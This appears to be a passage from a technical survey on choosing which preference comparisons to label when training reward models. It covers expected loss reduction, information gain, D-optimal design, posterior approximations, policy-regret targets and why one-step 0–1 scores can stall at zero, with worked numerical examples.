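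The log-loss version was the best method or tied for best in 12 of the 14 settings. It beat random selection in 10 settings and tied with it in 4, where a win meant that the two averages differed by more than the sum of their standard deviations. Its advantage varied a lot. On photographs from wildlife cameras, with a shift between the first images and the test images, its accuracy averaged over the whole labelling process was 85.2%, against 79.8% for random selection and 80.1% for information gain. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, average accuracy without a shift was 81.7% for expected loss reduction and 80.7% for random selection. The log-loss version beat the 0–1 version in 2 settings and tied with it in the other 12.

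The count of 12 is somewhat generous because it includes five settings in which the strongest competitor, BADGE, had no result. BADGE picks varied images likely to change the network's last layer a lot. It won the two settings outside the 12, but it was so slow that it finished only 9 of the 14 experiments within two weeks.

Some features of these experiments don't carry over to reward models. The correct label of a photograph is rarely in dispute, but raters often disagree about which response is better, so a single preference label usually gives less information. Most of the image experiments also started with 5,000 to 20,000 labels, enough to train a reasonable classifier before selection began. Dropout may also be a poor source of posterior samples for preferences. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) used dropout to select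 comparisons of simulated robot movements by information gain, and the reward model learned no faster than with random comparisons.

There seems to be no published test of expected loss reduction on a language reward model. The log-loss version is also called expected predictive information gain (EPIG). *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) shows that the two scores differ only by a constant for classification. There seems to be no test of EPIG on a language reward model either.

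The closest recent work, *When, Where, How* (2026), deals with tabular data. It uses a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that takes labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the labels of new rows without changing its weights. To find out how labelling a candidate row would change the predictions, the method adds that row to the input with each of its possible labels in turn. For 10,000 candidates with two possible labels each, this requires running the model on 20,000 extended inputs instead of training it 20,000 times.

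The network's predictions need not follow Bayes' rule, so, as with ordinary retraining, the estimated loss could rise whatever the answer is. *When, Where, How* avoids this by measuring the fall in entropy from the average of the later predictions instead of from the current one. The score then can't be negative, and it is zero only if no answer would change the prediction. A language model that judges responses after reading earlier comparisons in its prompt could in principle use the same method, but a reward model that learns by changing its weights could not.

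### Scores without a reference sample

Work on reward models has mostly used scores that need no reference sample. The oldest is disagreement within an ensemble of reward models that start from different random weights. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original formulation of RLHF already selected comparisons this way. With $M$ models, the score is the variance of the predicted choice probability:

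$$V_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_i^{(m)} - \bar p_i\big)^2.$$

In the example with four reward functions, the variance is 0.065 for A and 0.16 for B. The developer would therefore label B, even though B is almost irrelevant to the reference comparison.

For small variances, the information gain is about $V_i / \big(2\bar p_i(1-\bar p_i)\big)$ nats. A variance of 0.01 gives about 0.02 nats if the average prediction is 0.5 and 0.056 if it is 0.9. Variance therefore gives less weight to comparisons with a clear favourite than information gain does.

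The covariance calculation needs only an ensemble and its predictions on a reference sample, but a small ensemble can make the score unreliable. Across $M$ independently sampled models, the squared correlation between two unrelated predictions averages $1/(M-1)$ by chance. That is about 0.01 for 100 models but 0.25 for five, a common ensemble size. The score depends on the squared covariance, so these chance correlations inflate it, even over a large reference sample. They inflate it most for the candidates on which the models disagree most, so a developer using five models to calculate expected loss reduction could end up ranking candidates largely by disagreement.

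*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated information gain for a language reward model using an ensemble of small adapter networks on a frozen language model. On summaries of Reddit posts, information gain alone did no better than random selection. The paper's method, BAL-PM, adds the entropy of the selected prompts to the score, which favours prompts unlike those already labelled. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection in one evaluation and 68% fewer in another. The entropy term spreads the labels over the whole pool, including prompts that have little to do with how people will use the model.

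Shen and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a formula from the statistical theory of experimental design. They treat everything in the reward model except its last layer as fixed, so that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and $w$ the last layer's weights. The predicted reward gap is $w^\top d_i$, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes ordinary logistic regression. The Fisher information matrix measures how precisely a set of comparisons determines $w$:

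$$F = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top.$$

With many labels, the posterior for $w$ is roughly a bell curve with covariance $F^{-1}$. D-optimal design selects the comparisons that make the determinant of $F$ as large as possible, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. If $F$ already includes the earlier labels, adding comparison $i$ multiplies its determinant by

$$1 + p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i^\top F^{-1} d_i.$$

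The factor $d_i^\top F^{-1} d_i$ is the current variance of the estimated reward gap. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win and 0.048 when one wins 95% of the time. The score is therefore higher for pairs whose reward gap is uncertain and whose responses are fairly similar in quality. Shen and colleagues compare this to chess, where we learn little about either player from a match between a world champion and a beginner.

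They compared eight methods on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, using responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Stronger "golden" reward models supplied the labels in place of people. In every round they drew 500 prompts with 10 responses each, sampled 20,000 candidate pairs from them and selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs to label. They measured how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was. Over five runs per setting, D-optimal design did best, both with and without the earlier labels in $F$, and its results varied less than the other methods'. It did better with small batches and frequent retraining. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made labelling more efficient for every method in most cases.

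The score treats the earlier layers as fixed, so it leaves out the effect a label would have on them, although Shen and colleagues retrain the whole network after each batch. They also point out that the approach depends on informative embeddings. The determinant weights every direction in feature space equally, so a feature that matters only for Latin verse counts as much as one that matters for tax advice.

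The same matrix could take a reference sample into account. By a standard formula for updating an inverse matrix, labelling comparison $i$ reduces the variance of the reward gap in reference comparison $j$ by

$$\frac{p_i(1-p_i)\,\big(d_j^\top F^{-1} d_i\big)^2}{1 + p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i^\top F^{-1} d_i}.$$

The numerator again contains a squared covariance, this time between two reward gaps. Summing over $j$ gives a score similar to expected loss reduction, without retraining or an ensemble. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) relates an existing Fisher-information method to EPIG through approximations of this type, though it found no rigorous result for the general case. Shen and colleagues considered a related design, G-optimality, which minimises the variance of predictions on chosen new examples. They preferred D-optimality partly because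 it doesn't require specifying those examples.

### Keeping a posterior up to date

A formula for the last layer works because that layer is small. A posterior over all the weights is much harder to store. For a network with a billion weights, a full covariance matrix would have $10^{18}$ entries. Zhou and Biyik reduce the problem with a method called PreferenceEKF, which lets the weights vary in only 200 directions:

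1. Train the network on eight labelled comparisons and save its weights at 200 points along the way.
2. Find the 200 main directions in which the saved weights differ, and describe any new network by its position $z$ along those directions.
3. Represent the uncertainty about $z$ by a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix of 200 by 200 entries.
4. After each label, update the mean to $\mu + K(y - \hat y)$, where $\hat y$ is the predicted probability and $y$ the rater's answer, and reduce the covariance accordingly.
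5. Draw 100 networks from the updated bell curve and select the comparison with the highest information gain.

The update in step 4 is an extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The gain $K$ is large when the prediction is near 0.5 and the weights are uncertain in a direction that affects it. Each label requires only one update, whereas an ensemble has to retrain on all the earlier labels.

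Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. Each task had 150,000 candidate comparisons of short recordings and a budget of 60 labels. A program generated the labels, with some deliberate errors. They ran five methods of approximating the posterior, each with both information-gain and random selection. The table gives the difference in learning speed, measured as the normalised area under the curve of test log-likelihood.

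| Posterior approximation | Gain over random selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Markov chain sampling of the last layer | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

So the same criterion on the same tasks could help considerably or not at all, depending on the posterior. But the size of the gain is a poor guide to which method is best. PreferenceEKF finished 0.05 ahead of the ensemble when both used selection, and about 0.04 ahead when only the ensemble did. It learned so well from random comparisons that selection added little. With ensemble disagreement or total entropy as the score, selection didn't improve PreferenceEKF at all. In a separate test with labels from a crowd of human raters, selection didn't beat random choice for any of the five methods. Zhou and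 Biyik suggest that raters with different preferences are hard to describe with a single reward function.

PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes with selection, compared with 355 for the Laplace approximation and 780 for Markov chain sampling. Drawing 100 networks quickly would also reduce the chance correlations that affect the covariance calculation when there are only five. But the networks in the main experiments had two layers of 64 units, and 200 directions cover a much larger share of such a network than of a language model. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models that large.

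### Getting the order right in every pair

All the scores so far measure the amount of uncertainty. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues that they ignore whether that uncertainty leaves the better response in doubt. Suppose the estimated reward gap is 3, give or take 2, in one pair and 0.2, give or take 0.5, in another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the better response is already clear. The second range includes zero, so either response could be better. If the aim is to predict the preferred response in every pair, humans should label the second pair next.

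The paper turns this into a guarantee on the number of labels. Let $\lambda$ be the share of labels that each pair receives and $F_\lambda$ the resulting Fisher information per label. The difficulty of a problem is

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_i \frac{d_i^\top F_\lambda^{-1} d_i}{(w^\top d_i)^2}.$$

After $n$ labels, the variance of the estimated gap in pair $i$ is roughly the numerator divided by $n$. So $\rho^*$ is about the number of labels at which the standard error in the hardest pair equals its true gap, under the best possible allocation. The true gaps are unknown, so the paper's algorithm estimates them as it collects labels. With high probability, it gets every pair right after a number of labels proportional to $\rho^*$, apart from logarithmic factors and additional terms, including one for a warm-up phase. This total includes a final round that collects a second set of labels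 for the selected comparisons, because the proof doesn't hold if the final estimate uses labels chosen in response to earlier answers.

If the reward gaps are moderate, no method that is equally reliable on all such problems can do much better than $\rho^*$. The paper's upper and lower bounds differ by a constant, part of which depends on the largest gap. That part is about 1.2 if no gap exceeds 2 and about 19 if gaps go up to 5.

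For practical use, the paper proposes a simpler rule that selects the pair with the largest $D_i - |\hat w^\top d_i|$, where $D_i$ is the margin of error and $\hat w^\top d_i$ is the estimated gap. The two pairs above would score −1 and 0.3. In an idealised problem with $k$ unrelated pairs, where one has a small gap $\epsilon$ and the others have a gap of 1, a rule based only on the margin of error needs on the order of $k/\epsilon^2$ labels, while the new rule needs on the order of $k + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

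The improvement was smaller on real data. The researchers trained a linear layer on frozen embeddings from Gemma 2, a small Google model, using Anthropic's preference data and batches of 50 labels. Averaged over 50 runs, the simple rule predicted held-out preferences better than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal design did well early but then stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. In a second test, the trained reward models each picked the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models evaluated the picks. Both rated the simple rule's picks above those of all five alternatives, but some differences were within the margin of error.

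The guarantee assumes that the reward is exactly linear in fixed features and that no pair is a perfect tie. It also assumes the algorithm can request many labels for the same pair, whereas each pair in Anthropic's data has one fixed label. Finally, it requires the right order in every pair, however little the order matters. In the idealised problem, a pair with a true gap of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 labels to settle, even though raters would split almost exactly 50–50 between the two responses.

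## Which loss the labels should reduce

The optimality argument also assumes that the score measures the loss the developer wants to reduce. So far, the score has measured the reward model's loss in predicting which response a rater will prefer. But users see only the policy's responses, and a label can improve the reward model without improving the policy.

### Three targets

*Comparison error* is the average loss on the reference comparisons, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,\hat p)]$, where $Y$ is a rater's choice and $\hat p$ is the probability that the reward model gave it. *Reward error* is the average squared error in the estimated reward gap between two responses to the same prompt:

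$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)) - (r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)^2\Big].$$

It uses gaps because comparisons can't measure absolute rewards. *Policy regret* is the true reward lost by using the trained policy $\hat\pi$ instead of the best available one:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi;r) - J(\hat\pi;r), \qquad J(\pi;r) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y).$$

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) subtracts the KL penalty from $J$ and sums the regret over successive rounds of training.

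If the policy always gives the response with the highest estimated reward, a small error in the estimated reward gap between every pair of responses guarantees a small regret. Suppose the policy gives $\hat y$ when $y^*$ is the best response. The regret is the true reward gap between $y^*$ and $\hat y$. The reward model must have estimated this gap at zero or less, so the regret can't exceed the error in that estimate. The converse doesn't hold, because large errors on other pairs need not cause any regret.

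For example, a user asks about a tax deduction and the policy can give one of three responses. Response A relies on a specific rule. Its reward is 3 if the rule is still in force and −3 if it isn't, and the learner is 90% sure it is. Responses B and C give general advice. One has a reward of 2 and the other −2, and the learner thinks either is equally likely to be the better one. For simplicity, the rater always prefers the response with the higher reward. The policy gives the response with the highest expected reward, which is currently A at 2.4.

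| Label requested | Comparisons predicted wrongly | Reward error | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| B against C | **7%** | **2.2** | 0.5 |
| A against B | 17% | 8.0 | **0.2** |

Comparing B with C removes most of the comparison and reward errors. It doesn't change the policy, because the better of the two is worth 2 and A is still worth 2.4. Comparing A with B reduces those errors much less, but it shows whether the rule is in force. If it isn't, the policy switches from A, which would then have an expected reward of −3, to general advice, which has an expected reward of 0. Comparing B with C is therefore better for reducing the first two errors, but comparing A with B is better for reducing regret.

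Li and Yan prove that an existing algorithm, VPO, can keep comparing the wrong responses for a very long time. In their example, one response has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. VPO favours responses that might be much better than those of a fixed baseline policy, which here usually gives the good response. Until VPO samples the good response, it mostly compares the two bad ones, and those labels don't show how either compares with the good one. With a probability of at least 0.16, regret stays at 0.5 or more for $e^{r_{\max}/\tau}/2$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty. If $r_{\max}$ is ten times $\tau$, that is about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan's method compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, which makes regret grow much more slowly.

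### The value of a label to the policy

Expected loss reduction can use regret as its loss. The score of candidate $i$ is then the expected value of the best policy after the label, minus the value of the best policy now:

$$S_i^{\text{policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{Y_i}\Big[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi;r)\mid Y_i\big]\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi;r)\big].$$

Regret also depends on the truly best policy's reward, but that term cancels because no label is expected to change it. In the tax example, comparing A with B raises the expected reward from 2.4 to 2.7, so it scores 0.3. Comparing B with C scores zero, although it would become useful if A turned out to be wrong. With a KL penalty, the policy would shift slightly after almost any label.

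Decision theorists call this quantity the *expected value of information* and have used it since at least the 1960s to decide whether evidence is worth collecting. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, apply it to recommender systems, where the decision is which item to recommend and the evidence is a user's answer about which of several items they prefer. When there are two items, their model of the user's noisy answers is the Bradley–Terry model.

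They also cite a theorem that narrows the search for a good question. For any comparison, the system would recommend some item after each possible answer. If users always choose the item they like more, comparing those recommended items is worth at least as much as the original comparison. Good questions for the policy are therefore about responses it might end up giving.

The score takes little compute to calculate if the policy only picks from a list of sampled responses. For each possible answer, the developer can reweight a set of sampled reward functions, as in the estimator of Mussmann and colleagues, and see which response then has the highest average reward. If the policy is a language model that needs reinforcement learning, finding the best policy after each possible answer takes a new training run.

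*Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Jamieson, How and Girdhar, 2020) tested a version of the score on a simulated robot that explores an area and photographs it. The robot can send only a few photographs to a scientist, who labels each one interesting or not. For each photograph and each possible label, the program refits its model of the scientist's interests and plans a new route. The score is the extra reward that the new route should collect compared with the old one. Across 69,120 simulations of several selection methods, the robot collected at least as much reward with this score as with any alternative, and up to 17% more than with the next best. But the resulting model of the scientist's interests was less accurate than the one learned with information gain. The targets can therefore diverge over a whole series of labels,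 as well as in the example with three responses.

Labels of bad outcomes can also help a policy. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, searched small simulated environments for the set of states whose rewards would lead to the best policy. The best sets included states along high-reward routes and nearby states from which the policy could recover after a mistake. Early on, they also included traps, so that later policies would avoid them. Similarly, a harmful response that a language model might otherwise give can be worth labelling so that the model learns not to give it.

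### Information about plausible policies

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid calculating the best policy after every answer. Their method, IDRL, looks for labels that help to choose between policies that could each be the best one:

1. Sample several reward functions from the posterior and train a policy for each, which gives a set of candidate policies.
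2. Find the two candidates, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, for which the difference in total reward, $J(\pi_1;r)-J(\pi_2;r)$, is most uncertain.
3. Request the label with the highest information gain about that difference.

If the posterior over rewards is Gaussian, step 2 selects the pair whose reward difference has the largest variance, and step 3 selects the label that will reduce this variance most.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that collects food and can ask a person to rate four kinds. Only two routes could be best, and both pass the cherry but not the pear, so rating either one can't affect the choice between them. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. They also considered maximising information about which policy is best, but that would require a distribution over all possible policies. It would also waste labels on distinguishing policies that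 behave differently but earn nearly the same reward.

IDRL still only approximates the policy-regret score. In the tax example, suppose the candidates include a policy that gives B and one that gives C. The variance of the gap between B and C is 16, versus 7.2 for A and B, so the variance rule would compare B with C first. The rule's choice between candidate policies doesn't depend on how likely each is to be the best.

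In the experiments, a program used a reward function hidden from the learner to answer the learner's questions. The clearest results came from two tasks in which a simulated robot moves along a corridor and must stop at a goal. The learner received 20 ratings of short clips, and the table gives the regret of the policy it then trained.

| Selection method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
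| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | **2.4** | **2.2** |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Random selection and information gain both spread their questions along the whole corridor, so some of the 20 ratings went to stretches that had little to do with improving the policy. IDRL first selected clips near the robot's starting position, then moved on to others as the policy learned to move. Its policies were much better, but its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. IDRL took about 40 hours of computing time with frequent updates, while the other methods took two or three.

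IDRL's advantage was smaller in other experiments. In a driving simulation, it did only a little better than information gain. Lindner and colleagues also trained neural reward models on 1,400 comparisons in each of eight standard robot-control tasks. IDRL learned good policies faster on average, but it did about as well as the alternatives in some tasks and worse than random selection in a few. Part of this variation arose because IDRL's candidate policies also produced some of the clips available for comparison.

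### Choosing what counts as the same reward function

In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) let the developer decide which differences between reward functions matter. Like Mussmann and colleagues, they object that pure information gain counts irrelevant information. For example, different parameters of a reward function can produce the same behaviour, and paying for labels to tell those parameters apart is pointless.

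The developer specifies a function $f(r,r')$ that is high when two reward functions agree in the way that matters. The method selects the comparison after which two random draws from the posterior should agree most:

$$\arg\max_i \sum_{y} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{r,r'}\big[P(Y_i=y\mid r)\,P(Y_i=y\mid r')\,f(r,r')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{r''}\big[P(Y_i=y\mid r'')\big]}.$$

All the expectations are over the current posterior, so one set of sampled reward functions is enough to score every candidate. Information gain is a special case where $f$ is the log of the updated posterior probability of one of the two reward functions.

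In the tax example, the choice of which comparison to label depends on $f$. Suppose $f$ is 1 if two reward functions rank the same response highest and 0 otherwise. Expected agreement then rises from 0.815 to 0.95 if the rater compares A with B, but only to 0.82 if the rater compares B with C. If $f$ is instead the share of the three pairs that both functions rank in the same order, expected agreement rises from 0.71 to 0.83 for A against B and to 0.88 for B against C.

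Ellis and colleagues tested functions that compare predicted choices or the rewards themselves, so their experiments bear more on comparison error and reward error than on regret. In each test, the questions covered outputs from one domain, but the learned reward function had to work in another. In one test, the domains were two different models of a robot arm that feeds a patient. In another, the questions used Reddit comments from a veterinary forum, and the evaluation used comments from a philosophy forum. The new method beat information gain in all the tests. But a program simulated the raters in the Reddit test, and the "true" reward was a weighted sum of features such as sentiment and readability, which is much simpler than what a language reward model has to learn.

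On Reddit, the score for predicting choices beat another score on the measure that the other score was designed to improve. So even a well-chosen target doesn't guarantee the best result over a whole budget. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the reason may be that labels are selected one at a time.

### A guarantee on regret

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) aims for a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that its regret is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ under the learner's posterior. The paper uses demonstrations instead of comparisons. The learner chooses a situation, and an expert shows what to do in it, with occasional mistakes.

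Their score, PAC-EIG, is the information gain about the mistakes in the current policy $\pi$. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. If a language model's whole response counts as one action and the conversation then ends, $Q^*$ is just the response's reward. The regret relative to an alternative action is

$$R(s,a) = \max\{0,\; Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,\pi(s))\}.$$

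PAC-EIG uses this regret to sort the policy's action into three classes: correct if the regret is zero, approximately correct if it is positive but below $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$, and not correct otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less. If the regret is below $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ at every step, the total regret stays below $\epsilon$.

The proof shows that learning can't get stuck. As long as no policy meets the standard, there is a situation where the current action could be right but has a real chance of being seriously wrong. The expert would behave differently in those two cases, so a demonstration there provides at least a fixed amount of information. Since the learner starts with finite uncertainty, it must eventually meet the standard. The bound on the number of demonstrations is extremely loose. For one test environment, a grid of 64 squares with five actions,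 it is about 15 trillion when $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, while the experiments used 150.

In a grid of 100 squares with two possible starting points, PAC-EIG often reached zero regret within 50 queries when it gave more weight to squares the policy visits. Without those weights, it did about as well as choosing queries by information gain about the reward. In the 64-square grid, where the policy could start anywhere, targeting the reward gave similar results to targeting low regret. So the choice of target mattered most when a large part of the environment was irrelevant to the policy.

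Bajgar and colleagues explain in an appendix why they rejected simpler scores. They began with the one-step reduction in regret, the policy-regret score above, but it took too much computation because every possible demonstration requires a new posterior and a new policy.

Another candidate is information gain about the policy's total regret, which fails in a simple case. Suppose one action has a reward of 0. Of two others, one has a reward of 50 and the other −100, but the learner doesn't know which. Either would earn −25 on average, so the policy takes the first action. Its regret is then certain to be 50, so the information gain is zero, even though a demonstration could show which action is worth 50. PAC-EIG avoids this by tracking the regret relative to each action separately, because the regret relative to either uncertain action could be 0 or 50.

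They also tried two classes, acceptable and unacceptable, but the proof then fails because an expert would behave almost identically whether an action is just inside the limit or just outside it.

### The case for learning the reward well everywhere

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all the responses to a prompt, and that we shouldn't judge it only by the response it ranks highest. If the model correctly identifies the best of three responses, its regret is zero even if it ranks the other two in the wrong order.

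In reinforcement learning, the policy improves in small steps, by trying responses and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. Early in training it may rarely produce the best response, so the scores of mediocre responses determine how it changes. A method for choosing which outputs to label gives those scores too little weight if it assumes the policy will jump straight to the best response.

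Developers may also use a reward model more than once. McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model trained alongside one policy can fail when it is used to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy may try outputs that the old one never produced, and labels chosen to improve the old policy would not cover them. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL, which looks for a good policy in one environment, may not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalises.

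Harder optimisation causes a similar problem. If a developer later weakens the KL penalty, or samples a thousand responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, responses that were once too rare to matter can become the ones that users see.

A more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three studies in which higher accuracy did not reliably lead to stronger language models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that policies trained with PPO performed about equally well with all the reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when their training prompts differed. In those cases, even some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy. Accuracy on a general test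 set is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to reuse.

A developer who expects to reuse a reward model can include the later uses in the score. Lindner and colleagues suggest aiming for good policies over a distribution of environments instead of a single one. In the tax example, suppose the developer might later forbid responses like A that rely on a specific rule. The policy would then have to choose between B and C. Comparing those two would raise the expected reward from 0 to 2, for a score of 2, while comparing A with B would score 0. If the probability of such a ban is $q$, the average scores are $2q$ for B against C and $0.3(1-q)$ for A against B. Comparing B with C is better when $q$ exceeds 13%.

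## Why one-step scores can fall to zero before learning is finished

The optimality argument assumes that the next label is the last one. In practice, a developer buys thousands of labels and cares about the error at the end. A one-step score gives no credit to a label that doesn't reduce expected loss immediately but makes later labels more useful. With 0–1 loss, every candidate can score exactly zero while the reward model still makes avoidable errors. Roy and McCallum encountered this problem in 2001, when the 0–1 version of their method did no better than random selection. Twenty years later, Zhao and colleagues explained how scores get stuck at zero and proposed a way to prevent it.

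### Two comparisons that one label can't settle

Their smallest example has two candidates and two possible models. In a preference problem, the candidates could be two prompts, A and B, each with a long response and a short one. The models could be two plausible reward functions, one favouring detail and the other brevity. The table shows the probability that a rater prefers the long response.

| | If raters favour detail | If raters favour brevity |
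|---|---|---|
| Comparison A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Comparison B | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Suppose the learner starts with a probability of 50% on each of the two reward functions. (Zhao and colleagues start with 15% on the first.) The two comparisons make up both the candidate pool and the reference sample, and raters can label each comparison more than once.

The long response currently has a 0.45 chance of winning A and a 0.55 chance of winning B. The learner therefore predicts the short response in A and the long one in B, each with a 45% chance of error. Given the information that raters favour detail, it would predict the long response both times, with error rates of 0.4 in A and 0.3 in B. Given the information that they favour brevity, it would predict the short response both times, with error rates of 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.35 either way, so learning which one raters favour would prevent about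 10 errors in every 100 predictions.

Suppose a rater labels A. There is a 0.45 chance that the rater prefers the long response. If so, the probability of the detail function rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.6)/0.45 = 0.667, A becomes an exact tie with an expected error of 0.5, and the expected error for B falls to 0.4. If the rater prefers the short response, the probability of the detail function drops to (0.5 × 0.4)/0.55 = 0.364. The long response then has a 0.409 chance of winning A and a 0.509 chance of winning B, so both predictions stay the same. The expected error falls to 0.409 for A and rises to 0.491 for B. The average expected error is still 0.45 in both cases, so a label on A scores zero. The numbers for B mirror those for A, so a label on B scores zero too.

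Two labels on A do reduce the expected error:

| Answers about A | Chance | Probability of the detail function afterwards | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, long | 0.225 | 0.800 | 0.410 |
| One of each | 0.450 | 0.533 | 0.450 |
| Short, short | 0.325 | 0.246 | 0.424 |

The average error after two labels is 0.225 × 0.410 + 0.450 × 0.450 + 0.325 × 0.424 = 0.4325. The first label alone does not reduce the error, but adding the second reduces it by 0.0175. Ten labels on A would reduce it to about 0.396.

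*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation*, a 2020 tutorial, describes the same pattern in noisy experiments. It compares relying on one noisy result to judging a baseball player by one turn at bat. The value of repeating such an experiment follows an S-curve, which is almost flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The tutorial suggests checking for this by calculating the score as if the experiment were repeated several times. In the example, the score is 0 for one label but 0.0175 for a pair, so the one-step score is a poor guide.

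### Straight lines and corners

The zeros come from the shape of the expected 0–1 loss. Let $\pi(\theta)$ be the posterior probability of reward function $\theta$, and let $p_j(\theta)$ be the probability it gives to the first response winning reference comparison $j$. The learner's own probability is the average

$$P_j = \sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\, p_j(\theta),$$

and its expected error on that comparison is $\min\{P_j,\, 1-P_j\}$. Both $P_j$ and $1-P_j$ are linear in the posterior. The smaller of two linear functions is concave and piecewise linear, so its graph consists of straight pieces and never bends upwards. Averaging over the reference sample preserves both properties.

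In the example, the expected error rises from 0.35 to 0.45 as the probability of the detail function rises from 0 to 1/3. It stays at 0.45 until the probability reaches 2/3, then falls back to 0.35 as the probability rises to 1. The graph has corners at 1/3 and 2/3, where a prediction changes.

Each possible answer would lead to a new posterior, and under Bayes' rule the average of these posteriors, weighted by how likely each answer is, equals the current one. Because the expected loss is a concave function of the posterior, its average over the new posteriors can't exceed its current value. The score is the difference between the two. This difference is zero if every possible answer leaves the posterior on the same linear piece of the function, which means that no answer changes any prediction in the reference sample.

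The straight piece can also slope. At the original starting probability of 0.15, the expected error is 0.395. One answer about A would change it to 0.428 and the other to 0.377, but the weighted average is still 0.395. All the candidates score zero here too. There is an 85% chance that the learner's predictions are already the best possible, but in the other 15% of cases both predictions are wrong, and the score gives no reason to look for the mistake.

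When all the scores are zero, the program's tie-breaking rule determines which pair it selects. Suppose the pool also contains 98 pairs like the two necklace recommendations, on which raters split evenly. A program that breaks ties at random needs 50 labels on average to reach one of the two useful comparisons, if it can draw the same pair again. A program that takes the first pair on the list could request labels for the same useless pair forever. Once a rater has labelled A or B, the posterior is close enough to a corner for the next label to have a positive score. The method therefore does not always stay stuck, but while it is stuck it has no advantage over random selection.

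The economists Radner and Stiglitz described this effect in 1984. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains that if there are finitely many sensible actions, each is the best choice over a whole region of beliefs, so information that barely moves a belief inside that region is worthless. The paper also shows that small amounts of information always have value if the decision-maker can choose their most useful form, such as a small chance of finding out something decisive.

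In the preference example, suppose the long response in a comparison C contains an obvious mistake, so it wins with probability 0.10 if raters favour detail and 0.01 if they favour brevity. The information gain from labelling C is 0.032 bits, about half the 0.067 bits for A. But a win for the long response would raise the probability of the detail function to 0.91 and change the prediction for A. C therefore has a one-step score of 0.004, while A has a score of zero.

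Exact zeros become less likely with a larger reference sample, because a new label has more predictions it could change. *Large Classification-Risk-Optional Label Acquisition* considers the risk over a whole population and notes that 0–1 risk changes when a model update moves the decision boundary. With thousands of reference comparisons, almost any label will change the prediction for some near-tie. However, the expected error hardly falls when a prediction moves from just below 50% to just above it. The resulting scores are positive, but they depend on a handful of near-ties and still ignore any gain in confidence on the other comparisons.

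### When getting stuck does damage

In the earlier one-input example, expected loss reduction lost its lead after roughly a hundred labels because some runs had got stuck. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with two inputs and a small square in the middle where 30% of the labels were wrong. Expected loss reduction did well early on but poorly after about 200 labels. When they narrowed the prior on one parameter, expected loss reduction no longer beat random selection.

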